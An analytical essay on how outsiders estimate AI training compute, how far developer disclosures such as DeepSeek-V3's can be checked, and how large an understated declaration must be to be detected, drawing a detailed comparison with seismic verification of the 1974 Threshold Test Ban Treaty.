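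Estimates for GPT-4o conflict in a similar way. Nesov's post implies that OpenAI probably trained it with around 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while Erdil estimated its size at around 200 billion parameters. If all of those parameters were active, using that much compute would have required 150 trillion training tokens, nearly ten times as many as Llama 3.1, and even more if only some were active. Nesov says the model was probably much smaller than ideal for its compute, which would mean a lot of data, but 150 trillion tokens is a great deal for early 2024. Either the compute estimate is too high or the size estimate is too low, and OpenAI hasn't published anything that would show which.

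### How far to trust the disclosure

Treating Anthropic's statement as true assumes that the company counted correctly and reported honestly. No outside auditor has confirmed the figure. Kaplan and McCandlish presumably have access to the training records, so they are unlikely to be off by a factor of 3 by mistake, but the company had reasons to want a low number. It makes its researchers look efficient and supports their argument that regulators shouldn't rely on the size of single training runs.

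Anthropic is unlikely to have invented a low figure to escape regulation. IT之家 reports that McCandlish used the same post to support lowering the regulatory threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He also acknowledged that disclosing the information would put the company at some competitive disadvantage.

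Outside confirmation may eventually be possible. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor measures that include how it divides its compute. Evaluators with this access could presumably also check each model's training FLOP, though monitoring how compute is divided would not itself certify those figures.

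Even an accurate statement from one company would be a poor guide to others. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it can't see their data. If he is right, an estimator who divided every estimate for OpenAI or Google by four, as Nesov did for Claude, would end up too low. Developers that publish full details, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 405B, are also unusual, since they mostly release open models and have less to keep secret. A company proud of its efficiency has more reason to publish than one that spent ten times as much to get the same result, so overestimates may be revealed more often than underestimates.

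## Does combining several kinds of evidence narrow the error?

Combining estimates narrows the error, but usually by less than it would if the estimates were independent. Two independent estimates that are each good to a factor of 3 have an average good to about 2.2. If half of the error in each comes from the same assumption, the average is good only to 2.6, and averaging doesn't reduce a bias common to every method. Some evidence only sets limits on a run's compute, and has to be treated differently from an estimate. Estimators can also combine evidence to test a developer's own figures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model pass such a test, but that doesn't prove they are true or complete.

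### Averaging independent estimates

Errors in compute are factors, so estimators should average logarithms, which is the same as taking the geometric mean. Suppose one method gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and another 2.6 × 10^25, each with a nine in ten chance of being within a factor of 3. Either range alone extends below the European threshold of 10^25. The geometric mean is 2.3 × 10^25. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of n such estimates has an error factor of

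F = 3^(1/√n).

For two estimates F is about 2.2, so the range is now 1.05 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

A more accurate method should get more weight, and the best weights are proportional to 1 / (log F)², where F is each method's error factor. If the first estimate is good to a factor of 3 and the second only to a factor of 10, the first gets 81% of the weight and the second 19%. The weighted average is then good to a factor of 2.7, only slightly better than the first estimate alone.

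The first step is to check that the estimates are compatible. Two independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 3, should differ by less than a factor of 4.7 nine times out of ten. The two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 62, so they fail this test, and reporting their geometric mean of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would hide the conflict.

### When methods share assumptions

Suppose both methods in the first example rely on the same guess about how many of the developer's chips were used for the run. That guess is accurate to within a factor of 2.2, and each method also has a separate error of the same size, which brings its total error to a factor of 3. Averaging the two estimates reduces the separate errors to a factor of 1.7 but leaves the shared error at 2.2. The average is therefore accurate to within a factor of 2.6, and its range of 8.8 × 10^24 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP again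 includes the threshold.

In this example the correlation between the two errors is 0.5. The table shows the error factor of the average for other correlations and numbers of methods, when each method alone is accurate to within a factor of 3.

| Number of methods | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
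| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of methods can do better than two independent ones.

Correlations can be even higher in practice. The estimate of a hypothetical OpenAI run's compute from the company's chip holdings had an error factor of 3.6, mostly because outsiders don't know what share of the research chips a single run uses. A second estimate could start from data-centre power and be just as accurate about the number of chips. It would still need the same guesses about the share, the length of the run and the utilisation, so the two errors would have a correlation of about 0.96. Averaging the two estimates would lower the error factor from 3.60 to 3.55.

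Even the chip counts wouldn't be fully independent. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data centre holds, it infers the type from its estimates of what the owner had recently acquired. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site operational by the second quarter of 2025 held Nvidia B200s. An error in its estimate of Microsoft's purchases would therefore affect both counts.

A less accurate method can help more if its errors have different causes. An estimate from a single benchmark score is accurate only to within a factor of about 6.6, but most of that error comes from differences in developers' efficiency, which don't affect a count of chips. If the errors are independent, combining the benchmark estimate with the first chip-based one lowers the error factor from 3.6 to 2.9.

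That calculation assumes that neither method is biased. For the 2026 Claude models, Anthropic's efficiency probably made estimates from spending and from performance both too high. If three methods, each thought to be accurate to within a factor of 3, had all given 3 × 10^26 FLOP, treating them as independent would have produced a range of 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26, which excludes Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26. The range from any one estimate alone would have just reached 10^26.

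### Limits are not estimates

Chip holdings and site power give upper limits on a training run's compute, and averaging these limits with estimates would be a mistake. Only the lowest reliable limit matters. If a developer's chips could perform 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days but the site it used could support only 3 × 10^26, a 90-day run there can't have exceeded 3 × 10^26.

But the limits also have errors. If an estimator measures the same capacity in two ways, each good to a factor of 1.5, and always uses the lower result, the estimate will be about 13% too low on average. A safer upper limit uses the top of each method's range and includes all the chips that the developer could use. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a concern among US officials that Chinese companies had acquired the banned chips through overseas subsidiaries.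 If they did, a limit based only on chips inside China would be too low.

A model's published weights can provide a lower limit on its training compute. They show the number of active parameters, and multiplying that by six and by a credible number of training tokens gives the least compute that pre-training could have taken. Reinforcement learning and earlier runs can only add to that total. The limit is still valid, though less useful, if the developer understates the number of tokens, but it may be too high if the developer overstates it.

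Limits are most useful for cutting off part of an estimate's range. In the first example, an upper limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would narrow the range more than a third independent estimate would, from 1.05–5.0 × 10^25 to 1.05–3.0 × 10^25.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek published V3's weights in December 2024, along with details that most developers keep secret. It said it had pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. Pre-training took 2.66 million of the 2.79 million H800-hours used to train V3. Outsiders could therefore calculate the compute from the model and its data, then check whether the reported chips could have done the work in the reported time.

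The size of the model is the easiest part to confirm. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses the published configuration, which lists 58 layers with 256 specialised experts each. Every expert has three blocks of 2,048 × 7,168 parameters:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion.

That is nearly all of the declared total of 671 billion. Each token goes through eight of the 256 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. These nine experts account for 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. The rest are in attention and other parts that every token uses.

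Pre-training therefore took

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

H800s running constantly at their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in 2.66 million GPU-hours. The implied utilisation is 35%, within the usual range of 30–50%.

Other analysts have reported different utilisations for the same run. The differences come from how they count operations and which peak speed they use.

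| Operations counted | Peak speed used, trillion per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter per token | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| The same, plus attention | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
| Six per active parameter per token | 1,979 (8-bit) | 17% |
| Six per active parameter per token | 1,500 (8-bit, slower H800) | 23% |

The last row is Epoch AI's result, which assumes that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. DeepSeek's engineers later published figures that point to the faster version. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, which implies a peak of 989 trillion.

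Zhao and colleagues also reported that V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day using 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the chip-hours DeepSeek had declared. They put the computation at about 250 billion operations per token, versus 222 billion from the simple rule, which explains the rise in utilization from 35% to 39%. The higher figure would put pre-training at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

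DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, so the 16-bit comparison makes the run look more efficient than it was. Epoch AI thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much rather than so little. A likely reason is that V3's experts were spread across many chips, and each token had to travel to eight of them in each of the 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens out in the forward pass could have taken 11 days if all the traffic had used the slower network between servers. Returning the results and repeating the transfers in the backward pass could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by computing while data was in transit and keeping more of the traffic on faster links within servers.

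V3's benchmark scores, by contrast, made the declared compute look too low. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored considerably worse, a difference Epoch AI attributes to better algorithms. Under the weighting proposed earlier, the scores should have made little difference, because a benchmark estimate accurate to within a factor of 6.6 gets only 2% of the weight when the calculation from parameters and tokens is accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But this assumes that DeepSeek reported its token count honestly. Anyone who doubts that has reason to give the benchmark more weight, since it doesn't depend on what the company reports.

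### The dispute over costs and chips

At two dollars an hour, 2.66 million H800-hours cost $5.3 million. The press reported that training V3 cost about $6 million, which surprised many people because American developers were spending far more. Some suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost or hidden chips that it wasn't supposed to have.

SemiAnalysis made the most detailed case that the headline figure of $6 million was misleading. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that it covered only the chip time for pre-training and left out research, staff and the cost of owning the hardware. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, and put the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, shared around 50,000 chips of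 the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported V3's cost. This is mostly compatible with SemiAnalysis's position because the two concern different quantities, and a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. If SemiAnalysis is right about the chips, the 20,000 H800s and H100s could have performed at most 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 54 days at the same utilisation, nearly ten times V3's pre-training compute. This upper limit is consistent with DeepSeek's figure but doesn't confirm it.

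They disagreed more directly about R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3 and released in January 2025. Its paper didn't state the compute used for reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the figure would have shown that it had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI instead reconstructed it from the paper's graphs and DeepSeek's earlier work:

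8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 trillion tokens.

This main stage of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming about eight operations per active parameter per token, and cost around $1 million. The number of questions per step is a guess based on an earlier project, and halving it would halve the result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including V3, but adds that many claims about how cheap it was are overstated.

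The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reports no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded export controls. The researchers couldn't confirm that the company had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on that hardware.

Later allegations concerned newer models and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose sale to China the US bans. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was using several thousand of them. Unnamed sources said that smugglers had dismantled data centres in other countries and shipped the chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched", according to Alleyne's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'* (2025).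 In February 2026 a senior US official made a similar allegation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), but did not say how the government knew. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

These articles are another case of correlated evidence. Bloomberg and Alleyne were reporting on The Information's story, so they add no new evidence of smuggling. The official may have had separate intelligence or may have relied on some of the same people.

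The weights have since provided evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how the chip divides the work among its cores. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for traces of those numbers in finished models. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It matched two versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, to Blackwell chips. DeepSeek probably also trained V4 on Blackwells, but the traces can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

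The same method matched V3 to the H100's generation, which fits DeepSeek's account. But it can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek used the chips it named. Unemployment Labs also estimated that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the declared 2,048. It based that estimate on the model's active parameters and token count, and the token count comes from DeepSeek, so the match is more a repeat of the earlier consistency check than a confirmation of it.

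### What a consistent set of figures leaves open

The check on V3 shows that its declared size, data, chips and time are consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had claimed only 400,000 chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at 115% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is impossible.

A developer can avoid that kind of contradiction by changing two figures together. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million hours and declared half of each, the calculated utilisation would still have been 35%. Nobody can read the number of training tokens from the weights. The declared 14.8 trillion is similar to the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1, which makes it believable but doesn't show that it is true.

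The check also doesn't cover anything outside the declared run. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and DeepSeek may well do the same. Its pre-training figure wouldn't include those experiments, any failed first attempt at V3, or the compute used to build any other company's model that DeepSeek learned from. The University of Virginia researchers think DeepSeek probably distilled a model such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

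They also considered buying H800s, recreating DeepSeek's software and measuring the speed directly, but thought this would be slow and expensive. They suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead. A successful reproduction would make the declared chip-hours more believable for a given number of tokens, but it wouldn't show how many tokens DeepSeek used.

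## How large must a false declaration be before outside evidence exposes it?

A developer would have to understate its training compute about sevenfold for a good outside estimate to have a 90% chance of raising suspicion. With the less certain estimates that outsiders often have to use, the understatement would have to be 60-fold or even 450-fold. These figures assume that outsiders are willing to wrongly suspect one honest developer in twenty. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem from 1976, when they limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and each had to judge from thousands of kilometres away whether the other was complying. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and the main cause seems to have been a bias in the US estimates.

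### Comparing an estimate with a declaration

Suppose a developer declares D FLOP and an outsider estimates E. If E is far above D, either the developer has understated its compute or the estimate is too high. The outsider has to choose how high the ratio of E to D must be to raise an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms about honest declarations but lets more false declarations go undetected.

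Errors in compute estimates are factors, so the calculation uses logarithms. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of σ, and that estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. For an estimate with Epoch AI's "confident" grade, which has a nine in ten chance of being within a factor of 3, that means

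σ = log₁₀ 3 / 1.645 = 0.29.

To keep false alarms to 5%, the outsider sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the declared figure, D. This is the same factor of 3 as in the 90% range, which leaves 5% of cases on each side. The alarm therefore goes off when the outside estimate, E, is more than three times D.

Now suppose the developer really used R times what it declared. The estimates then centre on R × D instead of D. For 90% of them to set off the alarm, their centre has to be another 1.282 standard deviations above the alarm level:

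log₁₀ R = (1.645 + 1.282) × 0.29 = 0.85,

which makes R about 7. For an estimate good to a factor of F, the same steps give R = F^1.78. To cut false alarms to 1%, the outsider replaces 1.645 with 2.326 in the last two steps, and R becomes F^2.19.

| Error factor of the estimate | Alarm level, 5% false alarms | Understatement caught 90% of the time | Alarm level, 1% false alarms | Understatement caught 90% of the time |
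|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 3 ("confident") | 3 | 7 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 10 ("likely") | 10 | 60 | 26 | 160 |
| 31 ("speculative") | 31 | 450 | 130 | 1,900 |

If the outside estimate is rated "likely", a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, declare 10^24, and still have a one in ten chance of going undetected.

The 1% columns are less reliable than the 5% ones because they depend on the tails of the bell curve. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, covers a similar problem, estimating the size of a nuclear test. It warns that the curve roughly matches reality near its centre but almost certainly doesn't in its tails, and it finds no meaningful distinction between 95% and 99% confidence. Compute estimators have much less experience to go on than seismologists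 had.

Smaller understatements can be caught too. If the estimate is good to a factor of 3 and the alarm is set for 5% false alarms, a twofold understatement is caught 27% of the time, a threefold one half the time and a fivefold one 78% of the time. If the errors in the estimates are independent, a developer that understated four models threefold would have a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm, and an honest developer with four models would have a 19% chance. The errors won't be independent if the estimator has misjudged how efficient the developer is, since that mistake would affect all four estimates.

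The calculation also assumes that the developer declares its figure without knowing the estimate, an assumption a dishonest developer could easily violate. If outsiders have already published an estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer can declare slightly more than 2 × 10^25 and be certain to stay below the alarm level. Estimators could prevent this by giving their figure to the regulator in confidence before the declaration is due.

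### A run slightly above the threshold

A developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. The true figure would be 1.22 times the declared one. If outside estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, the chance of flagging this declaration as false is 9%, compared with 5% for an honest one. To catch this developer 90% of the time, the estimate would have to be accurate to within about 12%.

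No outside method comes close to that. Satellite images give a site's power to within a factor of about 1.5, and the best estimates of a developer's total chips are accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, but both measure capacity rather than the compute used in one run. Multiplying parameters by tokens can be accurate to within 10%, but only if the developer has reported both honestly.

The regulator could lower the ratio that triggers an alarm, but to catch the developer 90% of the time with a factor-of-3 estimate, it would also have to flag 84% of developers that truthfully declared 9 × 10^24. The developer also might not have broken any rule, because the European Commission asks for figures accurate to within 30%, and 1.1 × 10^25 is only 22% above the declared figure. Even inspectors with the training logs might find it hard to show that the developer had done more than round down.

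A developer that always declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP can train with up to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP before a "confident" estimate has a 90% chance of exposing the false declaration. For a "likely" estimate, the limit is 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Both limits are ten times higher for a developer that declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under California's threshold.

The smallest violations may not matter much. At 12 points on GPQA Diamond for each tenfold increase in compute, 1.22 times as much compute adds about one point. But a threefold increase adds nearly six points, and a developer that understated its compute by a factor of three would have an even chance of not being exposed by a "confident" estimate.

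### When nearly everyone is honest

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when false declarations are rare. If regulators receive 30 honest declarations a year and test each one at a 5% false-alarm rate, they will wrongly flag an average of 1.5 a year. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 21%.

Suppose one more developer declares only a seventh of the compute it used. The table shows what share of alarms would be justified if this happened every year or once every five years, using estimates accurate to within a factor of 3.

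| False-alarm rate | Honest developers flagged per year | Chance of catching the false declaration | Alarms that are justified, one false declaration a year | Alarms that are justified, one every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 90% | 38% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 73% | 71% | 33% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, most alarms are false in both cases. The stricter rate makes an alarm more credible, but more than a quarter of false declarations this large would go undetected. With estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10, the alarm would catch the same developer 40% of the time at the 5% rate. If false declarations came once every five years, only 5% of those alarms would be justified.

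A bias in every estimate would be far more damaging than these random errors. Suppose all estimates are double the true value because developers now train models more efficiently than the ones estimators use for comparison were trained. The false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 27%, or about eight in 30 honest developers. If estimates are triple the true value, half of the honest developers get flagged.

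A threefold bias in an outside estimate is realistic. If Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models is accurate and covers Claude Opus 4.x, the outside estimate for that model was at least three times too high. An estimator who assumed the estimate was accurate to within a factor of 3 would then have flagged an honest declaration as false.

### Four kinds of false declaration

The test above applies when the declared total is too low, but developers could also mislead a regulator in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the regulator's task into three checks: that declared work is as described, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. Different evidence is relevant to each check.

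The best evidence that a developer has understated its total comes from the model itself, because its size and performance reflect that particular training run, and published weights can set a lower limit on the run's compute. Chip counts and satellite images help much less, because the upper limit they set for a large developer is usually far above both the declared figure and the true one.

If the developer leaves a run out of its declaration, there is no declared figure to compare with an estimate. The omission is easy to notice if the developer sells the resulting model. If it keeps the model for internal use, outsiders have no prices or test scores to work from and must look for missing chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries,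 and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

Outside estimates of a site's compute are too imprecise to expose a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If a satellite image gives its capacity to within a factor of 1.5, the true figure could be anywhere from 8 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. The secret run would use only 8% of the site's annual compute, far less than the error in the estimate.

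The run could also take place in an undeclared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their factories are easier to monitor than the many small sites over which a developer can spread a run.

A developer could report the right number of chip-hours but declare training as serving users. Chip counts, satellite images and monthly electricity bills would all agree with the declaration, because none of them shows what the chips were doing. The hidden training run can also be small compared with the spending on serving users. OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on serving users in 2025, while a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in chip time, so including the run would raise that total by less than 2%.

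A fast power meter is the most useful instrument for this case, since it may detect the regular rhythm of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* casts doubt on whether inspectors could rely on power readings against a government with the resources to disguise its work. Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and serving even less clear. Generating the practice attempts takes about a quarter of its operations when the developer trains on every attempt, and a developer could falsely report that quarter as serving without changing how the chips behave.

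**An overstated total.** A developer might exaggerate to impress investors, or to create room for a secret run. If it declares 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10^26, the extra 10^26 accounts for chip time that it can use elsewhere. A developer can't perform more operations than its chips allow, which limits how much it can plausibly declare, but for a large developer that limit is high. The hypothetical OpenAI run in mid-2025 described earlier used 64,000 of the company's 820,000 chips, so the company could have overstated the run's compute almost thirteenfold without exceeding what all its chips could do in the same time.

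Exaggeration is easier to expose when the claim is about something visible, as Elon Musk's claim about the capacity of Colossus 2 was.

Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification and treat satellite images and public information as supplements to them. They suggest that national intelligence work is the one layer a government may be able to carry out alone. The others include monitoring devices on chips and interviews with staff, which would be hard to arrange without the other side's agreement.

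### A limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for enforcing a numerical limit by remote estimation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive energy, or yield, of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit was a political compromise. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised the American proposal to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990. They were supposed to exchange test data to make yields easier to estimate, but the exchange depended on ratification,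 so for most of that time they observed the limit without it.

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can record on other continents. Seismologists measured the height of the first waves to arrive, corrected it for distance and averaged the results from many stations to get a magnitude. They converted the magnitude M into a yield q, in kilotons, with the formula

M = A + B × log q + bias correction,

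where A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. Apart from the last term, this has the same form as the line that relates a model's benchmark score to its compute. The American formula came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

US officials put the uncertainty at a factor of 2. Seismologists quote 95% ranges, so 95 out of 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton test should have fallen between 75 and 300 kilotons. By the calculation used above for compute, a 5% false-alarm rate would have put the alarm level at about 270 kilotons, and a test would have had to be about 420 kilotons to have a 90% chance of triggering it. The Nixon and Ford administrations found this acceptable because they expected to detect repeated tests above the limit and thought the Soviet Union would gain little from a single undetected one.

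The negotiators also recognised that weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly. A diplomatic record published by the U.S. State Department describes an agreement that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the limit to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which police don't enforce at 58.7 because speedometers and radar are imprecise. By that standard, an estimate would have had to reach 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation was likely.

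### How a bias became an accusation

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits them well. An explosion of the same size therefore produced larger waves in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields unless seismologists corrected for the difference.

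American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. But they couldn't work out the exact correction for Kazakhstan, because the Soviet Union hadn't provided the true yields of its tests.

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit, and President Jimmy Carter's administration later protested in private. A scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but Van der Vink and Paine write that it chose one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. Seismic magnitudes are logarithmic, so half a correction can leave a large error. If seismologists had applied half of the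 right correction to the Alaskan test, they would have estimated its yield at 155 kilotons instead of 80 and concluded that it was over the limit.

From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the inadequate correction for these accusations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), published during the dispute, similarly attributed incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to account for differences between the test sites.

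The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this result if both countries were testing close to 150 kilotons. If a country ran 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would appear to be 225 kilotons or more. One set of estimates with a fuller correction put the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan at between 140 and 176 kilotons, with an average of 153.

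The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, and some analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the Soviet Union may instead have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site. It also notes that test sizes had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

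US officials made the case look stronger by misdescribing the uncertainty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might, with 95% probability, have been as high as 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance of this happening twice in a row was about one in 1,600. A 300-kiloton test was also as likely to measure 600 kilotons as 150, so the Soviet Union couldn't count on measurement error to hide the true yield.

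Ifft, an American negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that scientists couldn't refute the charges because the data could support yields on either side of the limit. British seismologists had corrected for the rock more effectively and got lower estimates, but the American side took years to accept that these were more accurate. As far as Ifft knows, nobody outside has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons.

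### The calibration tests of 1988

In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment said the most important step towards better yield estimates was to calibrate the test sites, by measuring the yield of a few explosions independently and comparing it with their seismic waves. Combining several types of wave could already reduce the uncertainty for large Soviet tests from a factor of 2 to about 1.5 or 1.6. Calibration could also remove the bias between the sites, which combining waves would not, and the agency expected it to reduce the factor to 1.3. With that uncertainty, the same calculation puts the alarm threshold at 187 kilotons, in line with the agency's own figure of 180 to 190, and a test of about 220 kilotons would be caught 90% of the time.

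The two countries carried out joint experiments that summer. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each team used a cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield.

Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* used existing calibration curves to estimate the Soviet explosion's yield from its seismic waves alone. The estimate, 113 kilotons, was very close to the on-site measurements. The paper concluded that this supported previous findings about the size of Soviet tests and compliance with the treaty.

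The Nevada experiment was more awkward for the US government, which had promoted the cable method as superior to seismology. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, the cable measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140. The State Department said the test complied. The cable method was uncertain even though it measured close to the explosion, because an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could change the result by about 50 kilotons.

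In February 1990 the US government stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested them. The treaty entered into force that December, with new rules that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests.

### Where the comparison with compute holds and where it fails

Estimating training compute and estimating the yield of Soviet nuclear tests both involve a numerical limit, an error that multiplies the result, and a formula calibrated in one place and applied in another. The American yield formula was calibrated on tests in Nevada and applied to tests in Kazakhstan. A compute formula is calibrated on Llama and other open models, whose developers have published the inputs, and applied to closed models. If closed developers need less compute to reach the same performance, the formula will overestimate what they used, just as the American formula overestimated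 Soviet yields. The 1977 panel's decision is a warning for anyone who estimates compute for a regulator, because an estimator who chooses assumptions that raise the estimate, to avoid missing a violation, will accuse honest developers.

Compute is harder to police than nuclear tests. Stations around the world record any explosion near 150 kilotons, so seismologists always knew that a large test had taken place and disputed only its size. A training run sends out no such signal, so if a developer leaves one out of its declaration, outsiders may have nothing to base an estimate on. The treaty also restricted weapons tests to declared sites, while a developer can train a model in any data centre with enough chips, or in several at once.

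The errors in compute estimates are also larger. Epoch AI's best grade allows for an error of a factor of 3, while uncalibrated yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of 2, which was controversial enough to help delay ratification for over a decade. The two superpowers also agreed on what a kiloton was, whereas two honest developers can disagree about whether to count the compute used for an earlier model or for synthetic data.

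Unlike a Soviet weapons designer, who couldn't change the rock under Kazakhstan, an AI developer has some control over the evidence. For example, training a model to forget famous texts would lower some estimates of its size, which would make an understated compute total look more plausible.

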